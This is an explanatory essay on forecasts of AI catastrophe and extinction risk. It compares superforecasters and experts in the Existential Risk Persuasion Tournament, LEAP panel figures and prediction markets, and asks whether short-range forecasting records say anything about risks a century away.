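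A bot called Terminator2 bet in a Manifold market on whether the median researcher in the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI will put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 5%. It bet "no" at prices of 80%, 60% and 56%, because the median in the 2023 survey had been exactly 5%. It then asked the market's creator which survey would count. The creator replied in March 2026 that the market would stay open until the results of the 2024 survey came out, which nobody had yet published. The bot had already estimated about a 55% chance of "yes" if the 2024 survey counted, so much of its case for betting "no" had rested on the wrong survey. In May the price was 69%.

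AI could help fill in the missing record. A sponsor could take a model whose training data ends in, say, January 2026, and have it forecast the P(doom) figures that experts stated over the following months. Testing the model on hundreds of these statements would give much better evidence of how predictable experts are than one survey of 21 people, provided the model could not search for the answers.

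### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war and disease, answered dozens of shorter-range questions, and argued with one another in writing.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The organisers could not sensibly pay people for being right about extinction, so they paid for arguments that persuaded others, accurate forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and predictions of what other participants would say (reciprocal scoring). For extinction itself, they mostly relied on people answering honestly.

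| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, discussed why persuasion was so hard in a LessWrong post quoted by Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was familiar hype, and that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions when he wanted to concentrate on a few. Other participants said that written comments were a poor way to settle complicated disagreements, and that replies could take more than a week.

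The 3% estimate may not represent the views of experts in general. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suspected that experts willing to spend months on such an odd project were also more open to unusual ideas about the end of the world. McCluskey met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though each participant saw only a fraction of the others.

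The way people are asked may matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be smaller for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and for experts, who mostly had settled views. That is plausible, but another commenter pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be large, since a thousandfold change would turn 3% into 0.003%.

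### What had happened by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the level of performance AI systems actually reached.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
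| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters did better on other questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the experts more so. For example, machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

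For a question about AI risk, though, the AI results seem more relevant than the price of hydrogen. One way to weigh them is to compare the probabilities each group gave to what happened. On the Olympiad alone, the experts had given the result 8.6/2.3 = 3.7 times as much probability. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives about 65, which would be very strong evidence if the tests were independent. But they were not independent, because one mistake, underestimating how fast language models would improve, could have caused all four misses. The true weight is therefore probably closer to 4 than to 65.

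That evidence also concerns how fast AI is advancing, while much of the disagreement is over how dangerous it would be. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that general AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%. A superforecaster who admits being wrong about the pace of AI could therefore still put the risk at 1%, a third of the experts' 3%.

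The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the people who did best on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of risk this century. The correlations were close to zero for every risk. If the best short-range forecasters had all been near 0.4%, or all near 3%, that would be a reason to prefer that number, but they were not.

Two accounts of a smaller contest disagree about who was furthest off. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated the scores by the widest margins, while Metaculus and Steinhardt did best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the same work but claims that experts were even further off than the forecasters. The first account is more detailed and fits the tournament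 results better. Both report that AI improved faster than nearly everyone expected.

### The 2026 panel and other current numbers

LEAP asks more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public for forecasts at regular intervals. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked about catastrophes in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years. These are the experts' median answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

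| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To combine the rows into one figure, a reader would need the probability of each kind of progress, and the panel's 23% isn't one.

The superforecasters on the panel do not seem complacent about AI in general. They gave a median 70% chance of an AI disaster that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. They also no longer expect powerful AI to arrive later than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI will outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work, assuming this happens by 2100. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said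 2050.

Estimates depend heavily on how bad a disaster must be to count as a catastrophe. *Prioritizing risks from AI* describes a study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a better than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if developers carry on as they are. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by that year at 1% at most. In the first study, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe, while LEAP's threshold is roughly 800 million deaths.

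The next table puts the main figures side by side. They are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Who, and when | What they estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if human-level AI exists | 5% (mean 9%) |
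| 21 researchers at ICLR, 2025 | P(doom) | 10% (mean 18.7%) |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of human control by 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Manifold traders, June 2026 | AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | 14% (price) |
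| Manifold traders, September 2025 | Bengio's next stated P(doom) | 40% (price) |

Different definitions explain only some of the spread. LEAP's experts gave a 2% chance, in the slow scenario, to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. The tournament's experts had given 3% to extinction, even though killing nearly everyone is much harder. The two groups evidently contained different kinds of people. The 59 safety leaders differ even more clearly, since many of them chose their careers because they think the risk is high.

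The same group also gives different answers when the wording changes. In the surveys behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median was 5% for a question about extremely bad outcomes and 10% for one about humans losing control of AI, according to Terminator2's comments on Manifold. Losing control should be a narrower route to disaster, so a consistent person would not give it a higher number. A market's forecast of researchers' P(doom) could therefore be right or off by a factor of two, depending on which question the market's creator picks.

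### Whether short-range records matter for 2100

People usually trust superforecasters because of their track record. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe the standard way to identify them, which is to give thousands of people at least 100 questions that settle within about nine months and keep the top 2%. With that many questions, luck matters much less than it does for a pundit who predicted one crash. Their review also ranks the signs of forecasting skill roughly by how well they work, with past accuracy first, closeness to the consensus of other forecasters second, and expertise (degrees, publications and media appearances) last. This is a problem for markets on famous experts' estimates, because most market creators seem to choose experts for their fame.

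In the tournament, the people who best predicted other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This would be good evidence for lower risks if skill at predicting others' views measured insight into the risks, but it may partly measure how well people understand other forecasters. People with typical opinions also have an advantage at predicting what others think.

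Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the tournament should have been able to change his mind. He wants people who doubt vaccines to defer to experts, so it seemed hypocritical not to do the same when the experts disagreed with him. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, and noted that the superforecasters and experts had also listened to each other's arguments without being persuaded.

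Nobody has shown that skill at short-range questions carries over to forecasts a century ahead. Superforecasters typically earn their records on questions that settle within two years. *Is it so much to ask* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters. Groups with good short-range records also disagree. In the summer of 2022, the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9%, while the Metaculus forecast on a similar question was 30%.

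Short-range tests may overrate forecasters who expect little to change. Two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", beat the individual forecasters on the tournament's first 38 questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. People who expect little to change will also tend to give low probabilities to anything unprecedented, whether or not they have thought about it much. The main exception was the questions about AI tests, where expecting little change made the superforecasters much less accurate.

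No realistic track record on extinction itself would be enough to distinguish a forecaster who gives it a 0.4% chance from one who gives it 3%. If humanity survives AI until 2100, the first will have given that outcome a 99.6% chance and the second 97%. Someone who initially found them equally credible should then give the first a 0.996/(0.996 + 0.97), or 50.7%, chance of being right. Separating them would take something like 100 independent dangers of the same kind. The chance that none of these happened would be 5% if each had a 3% chance, and 67% if each had a 0.4% chance.

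A short-range record can still weed out careless guesses, at least. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's typical participant, which puts them around the 3rd percentile. Combining forecasts also helped, as the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Superforecasters built their records on questions that can be answered soon, and Bengio's next P(doom) could be known within a year. A sponsor therefore has good reason to hire them to predict what he will say, but much less reason to prefer their 0.4% estimate of the risk to his own.

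The tournament's next batch of questions settles in 2030. The results will show whether people who forecast well eight years ahead hold different views about extinction from those who forecast less well. The first 38 questions could not show this.
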